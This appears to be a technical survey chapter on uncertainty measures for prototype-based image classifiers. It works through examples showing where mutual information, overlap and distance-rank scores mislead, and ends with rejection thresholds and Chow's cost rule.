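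The number of samples limits which combinations of scores can occur. Four completely certain samples can split between two classes only 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, so the mutual information must be 0, 0.81 or 1 bit. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) prove for two classes that the two scores constrain each other whenever the expected entropy is at or below $1/N$ bits, where $N$ is the number of samples. Their simulations support the same result for more classes. For an ensemble of five separately trained networks, the limit is 0.2 bits, and many confident predictions fall below it. Prob-PSENN largely avoids this constraint because extra draws take little computation, and with 1,000 draws the limit is 0.001 bits.

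### Confidence far from the training data

A one-dimensional latent space makes it possible to check what the scores respond to. Let the prototype of class A follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and the prototype of class B follow $\mathcal{N}(4,1)$. If one draw puts the prototypes at $a$ and $b$, the log-odds of A for an input encoded at $z$ are

$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = (z-b)^2 - (z-a)^2 = 2(b-a)\left(\frac{a+b}{2} - z\right).$$

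As with fixed prototypes, the $z^2$ terms cancel, so each draw produces a linear classifier that grows more confident as the input moves away from the decision boundary. The boundary lies halfway between the two prototypes, and the steepness is twice the gap between them. Snell and colleagues suggest that linearity does not hurt accuracy because the encoder can learn any non-linearity the task needs. *Interpreting What Typical Fault Signals Look Like via Prototype-matching* (2024) derives the same equivalence to a linear classifier for a network that diagnoses gearbox faults, where squared distance gave better average accuracy than the alternatives tried.

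At $z = -20$, a draw with prototypes at exactly 0 and 4 has log-odds of 176 in favour of A, so its probability of A is effectively 1. A draw favours B there only if $b < a$. Since $b - a$ has mean 4 and variance 2, this happens in 0.23% of draws. The other 99.8% favour A, although the input lies 20 standard deviations from the centre of that class.

The table gives the scores for three inputs, from numerical integration over all possible draws.

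| Input | Draws favouring A | Average probability of A | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the centre of class A | 99.5% | 99.2% | 0.069 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| 2, halfway between the classes | 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.347 | 0.653 |
| −20, far from both classes | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.023 |

All three scores are lower at −20 than at the centre of class A. Mutual information, which is supposed to measure novelty, is only half as high for the strange input as for the most typical one. A user would usually see even less than 0.023 bits, because that value depends entirely on the rare reversed draws. About four in five batches of 100 draws contain no reversed pair, and the mutual information computed from them is practically zero.

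With more dimensions, the score for a distant input also depends on its direction. Add a second latent coordinate in which both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, and place an input at (0, 20). It is as far from the centre of class A as before, but random differences between the prototypes in the second coordinate now largely determine which one is closer. About 61% of draws favour A and the rest favour B, nearly all with high confidence, and the mutual information exceeds 0.9 bits. A distant input therefore gets a high score if it lies in a direction where the two classes overlap and a low one if it lies in a direction that separates them. A test on a few unfamiliar datasets could make the score look good or bad depending on where the encoder puts them.

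Ordinary networks have a similar weakness. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) study classifiers built from ReLU units, which make the network linear within each of many regions of the input space. They prove that, under a mild condition on the network's weights, total entropy and mutual information both approach fixed values as one input feature grows without limit. The proof also covers ensembles. In the example above, mutual information approaches about 0.024 bits as the input moves further left. Pixel values are bounded, so the limit is only a guide to what happens with real images, but the effect can begin before inputs become extreme.

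Squared distance causes this effect, and similarities that fade to zero with distance avoid it. In their overview of prototype formulations, Li and colleagues give ProtoPNet's similarity as $\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $d$ is the squared distance and $\epsilon$ is a very small constant. With prototypes at 0 and 4, a softmax over these similarities gives A a probability of 50.02% at −20, but every draw would give nearly the same probabilities. The total entropy would then be almost entirely expected entropy, so under the usual reading, a novel input would look ambiguous.

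### An ambiguous input scored as novel

The scores have the opposite problem for the input at 2. This input is not especially unusual, since about one in twenty members of either class lies at least that far from the class mean. If the two classes are equally common and follow these Gaussians, even someone who knew both distributions perfectly would give each class 50%. All 1 bit of uncertainty is therefore ambiguity by definition, but the scores assign 0.35 bits to ambiguity and 0.65 to novelty.

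The boundary is near 2 in each draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The typical classifier is steep, so even a small shift in the boundary makes it confident. Half the draws put the input clearly on A's side and half on B's, much like the second case in the table of four samples. More training images would not reduce this disagreement, because the variation in Prob-PSENN's prototypes mainly reflects differences among members of the class.

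The split also depends on the scale of the latent space. If every distance in the example shrinks to a quarter, the means become 0 and 1 and the standard deviations become 0.25. The classes overlap as much as before and the total entropy at the midpoint is still 1 bit, but every log-odds value falls to a sixteenth of what it was. The individual draws therefore give probabilities closer to 50%, and mutual information falls from 0.65 bits to 0.02. Training would not leave the space at that scale, because an input at the centre of class A would then get a probability of only about 72% for that class. But the classification loss only rewards a scale that produces good predictions, whether or not it divides uncertainty correctly between ambiguity and novelty.

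Total entropy is high for an input halfway between two classes, as a user would expect of an ambiguity score. But problems can arise when a system acts on the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high and showing a counterfactual when only aleatoric uncertainty is high. In this method, the counterfactual is the nearest training example of another class. A counterfactual would be very informative for a digit between a 4 and a 9, but a system that followed this rule with Prob-PSENN's mutual information as its measure of epistemic uncertainty could withhold it.

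### Whether the two kinds can be separated at all

Researchers questioned this use of mutual information before anyone applied it to prototypes. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of ignorance ought to have and shows that mutual information lacks several. Suppose a learner's belief about the probability of a positive label is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance. Mutual information is then 0.28 bits and expected entropy is 0.72 bits, so most of the uncertainty counts as ambiguity before the learner has seen any data. If the learner instead knows that the label is either always positive or always negative, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit, although this learner knows more. The paper concludes that mutual information measures conflict between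 hypotheses rather than ignorance. It also measures conflict at the midpoint between two prototype distributions.

In an experiment that closely parallels the midpoint case, they trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and tested them on shapes closer and closer to squares. The added uncertainty should be ambiguity, which is roughly how an ensemble of ten networks measured it. A Laplace approximation, which draws weights from a Gaussian centred on one trained network, assigned most of it to mutual information. Prob-PSENN also draws from Gaussians within a single trained model, but it draws prototypes instead of weights. Expected entropy had problems too. It fell as the training set grew in three of four tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test images were no less ambiguous.

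Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) provide the most extensive evidence in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which compares methods on ImageNet. For each of the twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, they ranked the test images by expected entropy and by mutual information. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.78 for every method, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is legitimate, because ambiguous images are also relatively rare in ImageNet's training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The benchmark does not include prototype models, and the one-dimensional example shows a different fault, in which the two scores differ but the uncertainty is divided wrongly between them.

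Later work has found that the correlation varies greatly with training. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between its two uncertainty scores with a pretrained network and 0.312 with one trained from scratch. A correlation near 1 means the second score adds almost nothing, but a low correlation alone would not show that either score measures what its name suggests. Christensen and colleagues left three classes out of training and used the scores to detect them. As the networks grew, mutual information shrank to about 20% of the total, and expected entropy often detected the missing classes better than mutual information.

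*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) replaces entropy with variance, which avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues identified. For each class, it splits the total variance of the label into the average of $p(1-p)$ over the samples and the variance of $p$ between samples. This change does not help at the midpoint of the prototype example, where the variance between samples makes up about 70% of the total. There, the choice of formula matters less than the fact that the draws represent different members of a class.

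*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists other candidates, including reverse mutual information, which swaps the two arguments of the Kullback–Leibler divergence so that it measures how far the averaged prediction is from each sample, rather than each sample from the average. In the one-dimensional example, it is about 2.4 bits at the midpoint, 0.1 at the centre of class A and 0.6 at −20. It is higher for the distant input than for the typical one and keeps growing with distance. But it is still highest of the three for the ambiguous input, and its value at −20 again depends on the 0.23% of draws with reversed prototypes. Most batches of 100 draws would contain none of these and give a value near zero.

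A deeper objection is that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty that more data would remove, can disagree completely with the usual measure, mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an example in which all the training data come from one location, where the labels are coin flips. At a second location, every label equals a hidden bit that has no effect on the first. The mutual information between the hidden bit and a label at the second location stays at 1 bit however much data arrives from the first, but a single example from the second removes it. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only a different kind of data can reduce.

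Prob-PSENN's 0.65 bits at the midpoint belong to neither group. Young's example involves a fact that could be discovered, but no observation could reveal which 4 is the true prototype of the class, because the model treats every draw as equally legitimate. This also weakens the main defence of mutual information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) accepts that mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much prediction uncertainty more data would remove, but argues that it is still useful for choosing which examples to label next, because it approximates how much one new label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. That works if the parameters have fixed but unknown values. Prob-PSENN's prototypes do not, so labelling more digits halfway between a 4 and a 9 would not make the draws agree.

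*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also recommends choosing an uncertainty measure based on the decision it will inform. If the only decision is whether to trust the predicted class, we can use total entropy without deciding what kind of uncertainty is involved. It will flag the digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, but it can miss an input like the one at −20, which needs a score that accounts for distance.

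Mucsányi and colleagues similarly conclude from their benchmark that combining two separate estimators is better than splitting one. The best detector of corrupted images in their main test was the Mahalanobis method, which fits Gaussians to the encoded training images and measures how far a new image lies from them. Its scores were uncorrelated with disagreement between human labellers, their standard for true ambiguity, and had a correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary classifier's scores. Its lead in detection is less certain, because the researchers had tuned it on the level of corruption used in that test and the lead disappeared under stronger corruption.

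## Measuring uncertainty in the explanation

The input at −20 gets a confident prediction because class probabilities depend only on differences between distances, but the distances themselves show that it lies far from both classes. Vadillo and colleagues use these distances to compute two more scores, which concern the prototypes the user sees. The overlap score, $U_A$, measures explanation ambiguity, or how hard it is to tell which class's prototypes best represent the input. The distance-rank score, $U_E$, measures explanation novelty, or how far the input lies from its closest class compared with ordinary members of that class.

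### From sampled distances to two scores

Each random set of prototypes gives one squared distance from the input to every class. Over many sets, the distances to class $k$ form a distribution with density $f_k$ and average $\bar\delta_k(x)$. If $\hat c$ is the predicted class, the overlap score is

$$U_A(x) = \max_{j \neq \hat c} \int \min\big[f_{\hat c}(t),\, f_j(t)\big]\, dt,$$

which is the area that lies under both the predicted class's curve and the curve of its closest rival. The area is 1 if the curves coincide and 0 if they never overlap. It also has a practical reading. Suppose a coin flip picks one of the two classes and someone sees a single distance drawn from it. Their best guess at the class would be wrong half as often as the area, so an overlap of 0.4 means an error rate of 20%.

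For the distance-rank score, let $c$ be the class with the smallest average distance and let $x'$ be a random reference image of that class. Then

$$U_E(x) = \Pr\big(\bar\delta_c(x') \le \bar\delta_c(x)\big).$$

The calculation takes five steps.

1. Encode the input, draw $N$ sets of prototypes and record $N$ squared distances for each class.
2. Turn each class's distances into a smooth curve by kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on every distance and averages the bumps.
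3. Compute the area that the predicted class's curve shares with each other curve. The largest area is $U_A$.
4. Average the distances for each class and find the class with the smallest average.
5. Compute the same average for every reference image of that class. The share of images whose average is no larger than the input's is $U_E$.

Vadillo and colleagues use training images as the reference, which matters when setting a threshold. The number of draws matters too, because smoothing widens the curves and inflates their overlap. For the input at −20, the true overlap is 0.05, but a common rule for choosing the width of the bumps would lead to an estimate of about 0.06 with 100 draws and 0.09 with ten.

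$U_E$ is a rank, so a value of 0.68 does not mean that the explanation has a 68% chance of being poor. If new images resemble the reference images, half of them will score above 0.5, and Vadillo and colleagues found that scores for MNIST test digits were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In their example of an easy case, an image of a pullover had a $U_A$ of 0.004 and a $U_E$ of 0.16. Its distances to the pullover prototypes hardly overlapped with its distances to any other garment's prototypes, and 16% of reference pullovers were at least as close to the pullover prototypes.

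### Three inputs, four scores

In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, prototypes follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ for class A and $\mathcal{N}(4,1)$ for class B. We assume that each class's reference images follow the same Gaussian as its prototypes. For an input at $z$, the average squared distance to class A is $z^2 + 1$, so $U_E$ is the share of class A's members that lie no farther from 0 than $z$. The entropy and mutual information below are in bits.

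| Input | $U_A$ | $U_E$ | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on B's side of class A | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 2, halfway between the classes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| −20, far from both classes | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only $U_E$ detects the input at −20, where it reaches its maximum. The input's plain distances are about 20 to A's prototypes and about 24 to B's, each give or take 1. These ranges barely overlap, so $U_A$ is slightly lower than at the centre of class A, where it is 0.06. $U_A$ therefore misses this input, as total entropy does, and mutual information is also close to zero. $U_E$ would also flag the smeared 5 and the barred 7 from the first section, because both lie much farther from their nearest prototype than ordinary digits do.

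Both explanation scores, $U_A$ and $U_E$, avoid mutual information's sensitivity to the scale of the latent space. When every distance shrank to a quarter of its original value, mutual information at the midpoint fell from 0.65 bits to 0.02, while $U_A$ and $U_E$ stayed at 1.00 and 0.95. The scores don't change because shrinking the space narrows the two curves equally, which preserves their overlap, and keeps the distances in the same order.

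Overlap is still an imperfect measure of ambiguity, because two curves can differ in width as well as position. Suppose class A's prototype has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, class B's has mean 6 and standard deviation 2, and the input is at 3. Each class is closer in about half the draws, so the choice is as ambiguous as it can be. But the distances to A cluster around 3 while those to B range widely, so $U_A$ is only 0.42. A threshold that detects ambiguity between two equally varied classes could miss it between one that varies little and one that varies a lot.

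High-dimensional spaces cause the opposite error. Suppose two Gaussian classes, A and B, have means 4 apart in 40 dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction. A typical member of A lies at a squared distance of 40 from A's mean and 56 from B's. Someone who knew both distributions would give A a probability above 99.9%. But random differences between prototypes in the other 39 directions spread out the distances to both classes, so $U_A$ is about 0.6. Training can counteract this by moving the classes farther apart, as the pullover's score of 0.004 suggests.

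### What the average distance leaves out

A distribution over prototypes should reveal more about novelty than a single point could. For $U_E$, it does not. To see why, write a random prototype of class $k$ as $r_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_k$. Expanding the square gives the earlier formula for the average squared distance:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z - r_k\rVert^2 = \lVert z - \mu_k\rVert^2 - 2\,(z-\mu_k)\cdot\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 = \lVert z - \mu_k\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_k.$$

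The middle term vanishes because $\varepsilon$ averages to zero. The trace depends on the class but not on the input, so it appears on both sides of the comparison in $U_E$ and cancels:

$$U_E(x) = \Pr\big(\lVert z' - \mu_c\rVert^2 \le \lVert z - \mu_c\rVert^2\big).$$

Within a class, $U_E$ therefore ranks images only by their distance to the mean. A model with one fixed prototype at that mean would rank them the same way. By the same algebra, if the model reuses one finite set of draws for all images, the ranking depends only on the distance to the average of the drawn prototypes. Making new draws for each image adds random noise to the ranking.

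*A Simple and Explainable Method for Uncertainty Estimation Using Attribute Prototype Networks* (Zelenka, Göhring and colleagues, 2023) detects out-of-distribution inputs by their distance to the nearest prototype, using fixed prototypes with no distribution over their positions.

The trace does affect which class $U_E$ uses, and that class can differ from the predicted one. In an earlier example, class A's prototype had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, class B's had mean 4 and standard deviation 3, and the input was at 2.5. Averaged over random prototypes, the probability of B was about 52%, so the model predicts B. But the average squared distance is 6.25 + 1 = 7.25 to A and 2.25 + 9 = 11.25 to B, so $U_E$ compares the input with members of A. That gives a score of 0.99, whereas a comparison with members of B would give 0.38. The user would see prototypes of B beside a warning about A.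 Computing $U_E$ for the predicted class would avoid this.

A two-dimensional example shows what is lost by using only the mean. Suppose the codes of handwritten 7s have mean (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 in the first direction, which might correspond to slant, and 0.5 in the second. One input lies at (6, 0) and another at (0, 3).

| Input | $U_E$ | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Typical squared distance to the nearest of 100 prototypes |
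|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0), a steeply slanted 7 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.2 |
| (0, 3), a shape that no 7 has | 0.68 | 36 | 4 |

$U_E$ ranks these inputs in the wrong order. Steeply slanted 7s are uncommon but real, and a hundred random prototypes will usually include a close match to show the user. No prototype is close to the other input, but it gets the lower novelty score because its plain distance to the mean is half as large.

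The Mahalanobis distance corrects this by measuring each deviation relative to the class's own spread in that direction:

$$d_M^2 = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z-\mu_k).$$

The slanted 7 lies 2 standard deviations from the mean and the other shape lies 6 away, so their squared distances are 4 and 36. Prob-PSENN already learns $\Sigma_k$, so this score would need no extra training. But the score divides by estimated variances, which may be far too small in some direction if a class has few training images. Ordinary new images would then look extremely novel.

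The Gaussian log-likelihood equals $-\tfrac12 d_M^2 - \tfrac12 \log\det\Sigma_k$ plus a constant, so within one class it gives the same ranking as the Mahalanobis distance. A mixture of several Gaussians can change that ranking. Suppose half the 7s have bars and their codes cluster around 3 on a line, while the others cluster around −3, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. An input at 0 belongs to neither group but is at the class mean, so its $U_E$ is 0. A single Gaussian fitted to all the 7s would give this input the highest likelihood, whereas a two-part mixture would give it a tiny one.

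Even a class with a single cluster has very few members near its mean if the latent space has many dimensions. In 40 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, nearly all members lie at squared distances between 20 and 65 from the mean. If the encoder placed an unusually bland image at the mean, the image would get a $U_E$ of 0, even though no training image was like it.

### Ambiguity and novelty rise together

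The input at 2 scores 0.95 for novelty although only its class is in doubt. Any point between two classes lies towards the edge of both, so $U_E$ tends to rise there along with $U_A$. An ambiguous input therefore appears more novel when training separates the classes better. In one dimension, the midpoint between two class means has a $U_E$ of 0.68 when the means are 2 standard deviations apart, 0.95 when they are 4 apart, and 0.997 when they are 6 apart. $U_A$ is 1 in all three cases.

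This effect is weaker when an image varies in many other directions. In the 40-dimensional example, an image halfway between the two means but typical in the other 39 directions has a squared distance of about 43 from each mean and a $U_E$ of only 0.66.

Vadillo and colleagues mapped both scores for an MNIST model with a two-dimensional latent space. $U_A$ was high between the clusters of digits, and $U_E$ was high wherever the prototype distributions had low density. They subtracted $U_A$ from $U_E$ to isolate the regions with novelty alone. In the one-dimensional example, $U_E - U_A$ is −0.05 at the midpoint and 0.95 at −20, as intended. But it is also 0.91 at −2, where an ordinary member of class A might lie. $U_E$ is a rank, so it is already nearly at its maximum at −2 and barely differs between the edge of a class and a point ten times as far away.

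Two high scores also do not prove that an input is ambiguous. If the latent space has a second coordinate in which the classes do not differ, an input at (0, 20) resembles neither class but is nearly the same distance from both. Its $U_A$ is about 0.84 and its $U_E$ is 1.

Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, use a different model that keeps missing and conflicting evidence apart by definition. Their network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. Missing evidence, which they call vacuity, is

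$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k (e_k + 1)}.$$

Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence. With ten classes, 90 units of evidence for "4" lower it to 0.1. Splitting that evidence evenly between "4" and "9" leaves vacuity at 0.1, and a separate measure, dissonance, measures the conflict. An ambiguous digit with plenty of evidence therefore does not look novel, though it can under $U_E$. But vacuity flags unfamiliar inputs only if the network outputs little evidence for them, just as $U_E$ flags them only if the encoder places them far from the prototypes.

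Jeong and colleagues also trace both quantities back to regions of the image and draw each as a heatmap. For a digit that looks like both a 4 and a 9, a heatmap could highlight the gap at the top that makes it ambiguous. Prob-PSENN shows complete digits from both classes, so the user has to find the difference.

### Support, counterarguments and alternative forms

The prototypes sampled to compute the scores also provide the images that explain them. The closest prototypes serve as support, the closest ones from a rival class serve as counterarguments, and the farthest ones show alternative forms.

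For the digit that resembles both a 4 and a 9, Vadillo and colleagues plot the estimated density of its distances to each class. These curves, which also determine $U_A$, overlap heavily. A box plot shows how the probabilities of "4" and "9" vary across the draws, and these overlap too. Below the plots, the input appears next to sampled 4s and 9s, sorted by distance.

The closest 4s and the closest 9s match this digit about equally well, so a user can see why the model is unsure and which feature would distinguish the two. The draws for a clearly written 6 also include a closest 5, but it is much farther away. The display therefore needs to include the distances, or users may take every prototype from another class as a reason for doubt.

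If the model predicts "4", the alternative forms might include a 4 with an open top when the input's top is closed. The user can learn about the class from such pictures, but they are not evidence for the prediction. They also become stranger as the number of draws grows, because the farthest of a thousand draws comes from the extreme edge of the distribution. One display by Vadillo and colleagues shows the four closest prototypes and the most distant one for each of the four most likely classes, twenty pictures in all.

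The two scores can guide what to show. When $U_A$ is high and $U_E$ is moderate, counterarguments are useful because both classes have prototypes that resemble the input. When an input is far from every prototype, showing more prototypes would mislead, and a warning that the model has no representative example would be more informative.

Vadillo and colleagues interpret the overlapping probabilities in the box plot as evidence of ambiguity, but part of the same variation could count as novelty if measured by mutual information.

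### Comparing reasons instead of images

Distances between encoded images measure whether an input resembles the training data. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces PCX, a method that instead checks whether the network reached its answer in a familiar way. PCX works on an ordinary trained classifier and needs no prototype layer.

PCX treats each channel in a chosen layer as a concept, such as a feather texture or the colour red. It then computes how much each concept contributed to the predicted class. Its main technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's portion among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. The result is a vector $\nu$ of concept relevances for each image.

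For each class $k$, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors of the training images and scores a new image by its log-likelihood:

$$L^k(\nu) = \log \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}\big(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k\big).$$

Each prototype is a mean $\mu_i^k$ and represents a typical way the network arrives at the class. The user sees the training image closest to it. The difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$ shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. In one example, the network correctly recognised a flamingo but relied more than usual on water and less on the colour red. In another, it recognised an ostrich behind a fence, and PCX marked the prediction as an outlier because the fence had contributed strongly while the shape of the head had not. $U_E$ could be high for such an image, but it would not show which concepts were responsible.

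$U_E$ ignores the shape of the distribution. To test how much that shape matters, Dreyer and colleagues also compared the likelihood with the plain distance to the mean, using one Gaussian per class. The table gives the AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images, averaged over three network designs and four sets of unfamiliar images.

| Training data | Distance to the mean | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
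| Birds | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.809 | 0.872 |
| ImageNet | 0.988 | 0.991 |

The likelihood was better on average for all three, but the gain was large only on CIFAR-10. In a harder test, the method had to detect animals from species it had not modelled but in the same family as those it had, such as an unfamiliar terrier among terriers. With the means held fixed, switching from distance to likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.709, from 0.770 to 0.788 and from 0.777 to 0.828 for the three networks.

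Changing what the vectors describe made a bigger difference. When Dreyer and colleagues replaced relevances with activations, which measure how strongly a concept is present whether or not the network uses it, the AUROC in the same test fell to 0.61 or less for every network. This suggests that adding the covariance to $U_E$ would help less than measuring distance in a better space, though they tested ordinary classifiers on much more varied images than Prob-PSENN's digits.

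PCX can miss a bad explanation if it is typical of the class. One of the networks classified a blurry, unrelated photograph as a Windsor tie, and PCX did not flag the result as unusual. Many training pictures of ties were low in resolution, so blur had become part of a typical explanation for the class. PCX prototypes also summarise the network's behaviour without affecting its predictions, whereas the distances in Prob-PSENN directly determine its output.

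### The size of a sufficient explanation

A prediction may also be unreliable if its explanation has to be long. A formally sufficient explanation is a set of facts about an input that guarantees the predicted class, whatever else is true of the input. A prediction that a few facts can guarantee has a comfortable margin, but if it takes hundreds, a small change to the input might have changed the prediction.

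The penguin example of Soria and colleagues shows how to count the facts. A part-based model has five prototypes, and $a_1, \dots, a_5$ measure how strongly each one matches the photograph. The score for "royal penguin" exceeds the score for "emperor penguin" by

$$10a_4 + 15a_5 - 10a_1 - 10a_2 - 2a_3.$$

The matches are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, so the royal penguin leads by 68. Suppose the explanation lists only the strongest match, $a_4 = 8$, a royal penguin's beak. Every other match must then be between 0 and 8. In the worst case the lead is 80 − 80 − 80 − 16 = −96, so the beak alone does not guarantee the answer. Adding the next strongest match, $a_2 = 3$, limits the remaining ones to at most 3. The worst case becomes 80 − 30 − 30 − 6 = 14, so two facts are sufficient. If the beak had matched at only 6, the worst case would be −6 and the explanation would need a third fact.

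Soria and colleagues applied this procedure to ProtoPNets trained on several datasets. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed for a sufficient explanation.

| Dataset | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Pets | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Birds | 217.0 | 352.0 |

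Wrong predictions needed longer explanations on average than correct ones on every dataset, so Soria and colleagues suggested explanation size as a possible measure of uncertainty. The ratio between the two averages varies from more than eleven on cars to barely above one on CIFAR-100. These averages don't show how well size would identify individual errors, since a few very long explanations can raise an average considerably.

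Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested explanation size more directly, using pixels instead of prototypes. Their system, VeriX+, looks for a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, keeps the predicted class the same even if every other pixel changes by a small amount (up to 5% on MNIST), and it uses a verification program to prove this. For a small MNIST network, the explanation averaged 177 of the 784 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones.

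Size detected wrong predictions about as well as the highest class probability did. In tests where half the predictions were wrong, a simple classifier that combined both signals correctly labelled 82% of MNIST predictions and 73% of traffic-sign predictions as right or wrong. Size was better than the highest class probability at detecting unfamiliar images. When Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10 and pictures of traffic signs, size separated them from digits with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.98 respectively.

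An explanation's size reflects how fragile the prediction is, which is related to error but not the same as it. When Wu and colleagues altered digits to mislead a network, the explanations for altered digits that it still classified correctly averaged 466 pixels, more than those for ordinary digits that it got wrong. Computing these explanations is also slow. The fastest version of VeriX+ took 28 seconds per image for a tiny MNIST network and about six minutes for a small CIFAR-10 network. The method of Soria and colleagues avoids the verification programs that VeriX+ relies on by using similarities to prototypes.

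Counting prototypes in order of strength would be useless in a model with one fixed prototype per class and fixed weights, because every explanation would have a size of one. The nearest prototype always determines the prediction, so knowing that the prototype of a 6 is nearest is enough to guarantee the answer "6". Soria and colleagues also propose a count that would still vary, which uses the triangle inequality and the known distances between prototypes to limit where an input can lie.

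If two fixed prototypes are at 0 and 4, an input at a distance of 1 from the first must be at least 3 from the second, so one distance is enough to determine the class. An input at −20 is 20 from the first, which guarantees only that it is at least 16 from the second, so the explanation needs both distances. This version of explanation size would increase for novel inputs even when the class probability is almost 1, but Soria and colleagues tested it only on ProtoPNets.

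## Setting a threshold and deciding whether to accept, reject or defer

The scores only rank inputs, so someone has to choose a threshold for acting on them. The threshold determines how many correct predictions the model withholds for each wrong one it avoids. Vadillo and colleagues tested this trade-off with the distance-rank score $U_E$ by discarding every test image that scored above the threshold. The table gives averages over five runs with 40 latent dimensions.

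| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | K-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without rejection | 99.4% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| Share rejected at 0.99 | 3.0% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 99.9% | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Share rejected at 0.95 | 6.8% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.7% |

The model misclassifies about 800 of the 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. With a threshold of 0.99, it rejects about 919 images, of which about 400 would have been errors and 519 correct predictions. About 400 errors remain among the 9,081 images it accepts. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 rejects another 833 images and removes about 177 more errors. This step rejects 3.7 correct predictions for each additional error avoided, compared with 1.3 at the 0.99 threshold.

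On K-MNIST, the same change rejects 862 more images to remove about 20 errors, so it rejects roughly 40 correct predictions for each error removed. On MNIST, it rejects 376 more images and accuracy stays at 99.9%.

Vadillo and colleagues also checked whether the rejected images were hard for a different model. The fixed-prototype classifier of Li and colleagues misclassified 40% of the Fashion-MNIST images that Prob-PSENN rejected at 0.99, but only 6.8% of those it accepted. On K-MNIST, the figures were 51% and 4.4%. High-scoring images therefore tend to be difficult in general. These error rates cannot be used as estimates of Prob-PSENN's own, which is only about 26% for the rejected K-MNIST images (see the table above). They also do not show that $U_E$ identifies errors better than a simpler score such as the highest class probability.

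### When a rejection is worth its cost

The standard answer is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Let an error cost 1 and a rejection cost $c$. If the most likely class has a true probability of $p_{\max}$, answering costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average. Rejecting is at least as cheap when

$$1 - p_{\max} \ge c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p_{\max} \le 1 - c.$$

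*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes and allows $c$ to differ between inputs. A hospital might use a low $c$ for scans that a radiologist can check in seconds and a higher $c$ for cases that need a biopsy.

The rule only requires knowing whether $p_{\max}$ is above the threshold. With $c = 0.2$, the model should answer whenever $p_{\max}$ exceeds 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A score that isn't a probability can therefore still support the decision, as long as someone has measured the model's error rate at each score level.

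The Fashion-MNIST counts give a rough version of that measurement. About 44% of the 919 images above 0.99 were misclassified, so rejecting them is worthwhile if $c$ is below 0.44. About 21% of the next 833 were misclassified, so rejecting those is worthwhile only if $c$ is below 0.21. The table adds up the losses from errors and rejections for 10,000 images.

| Cost of a rejection | Never reject | Threshold 0.99 | Threshold 0.95 |
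|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 492 | 398 |
| 0.3 | 800 | 676 | 749 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 860 | 1,099 |

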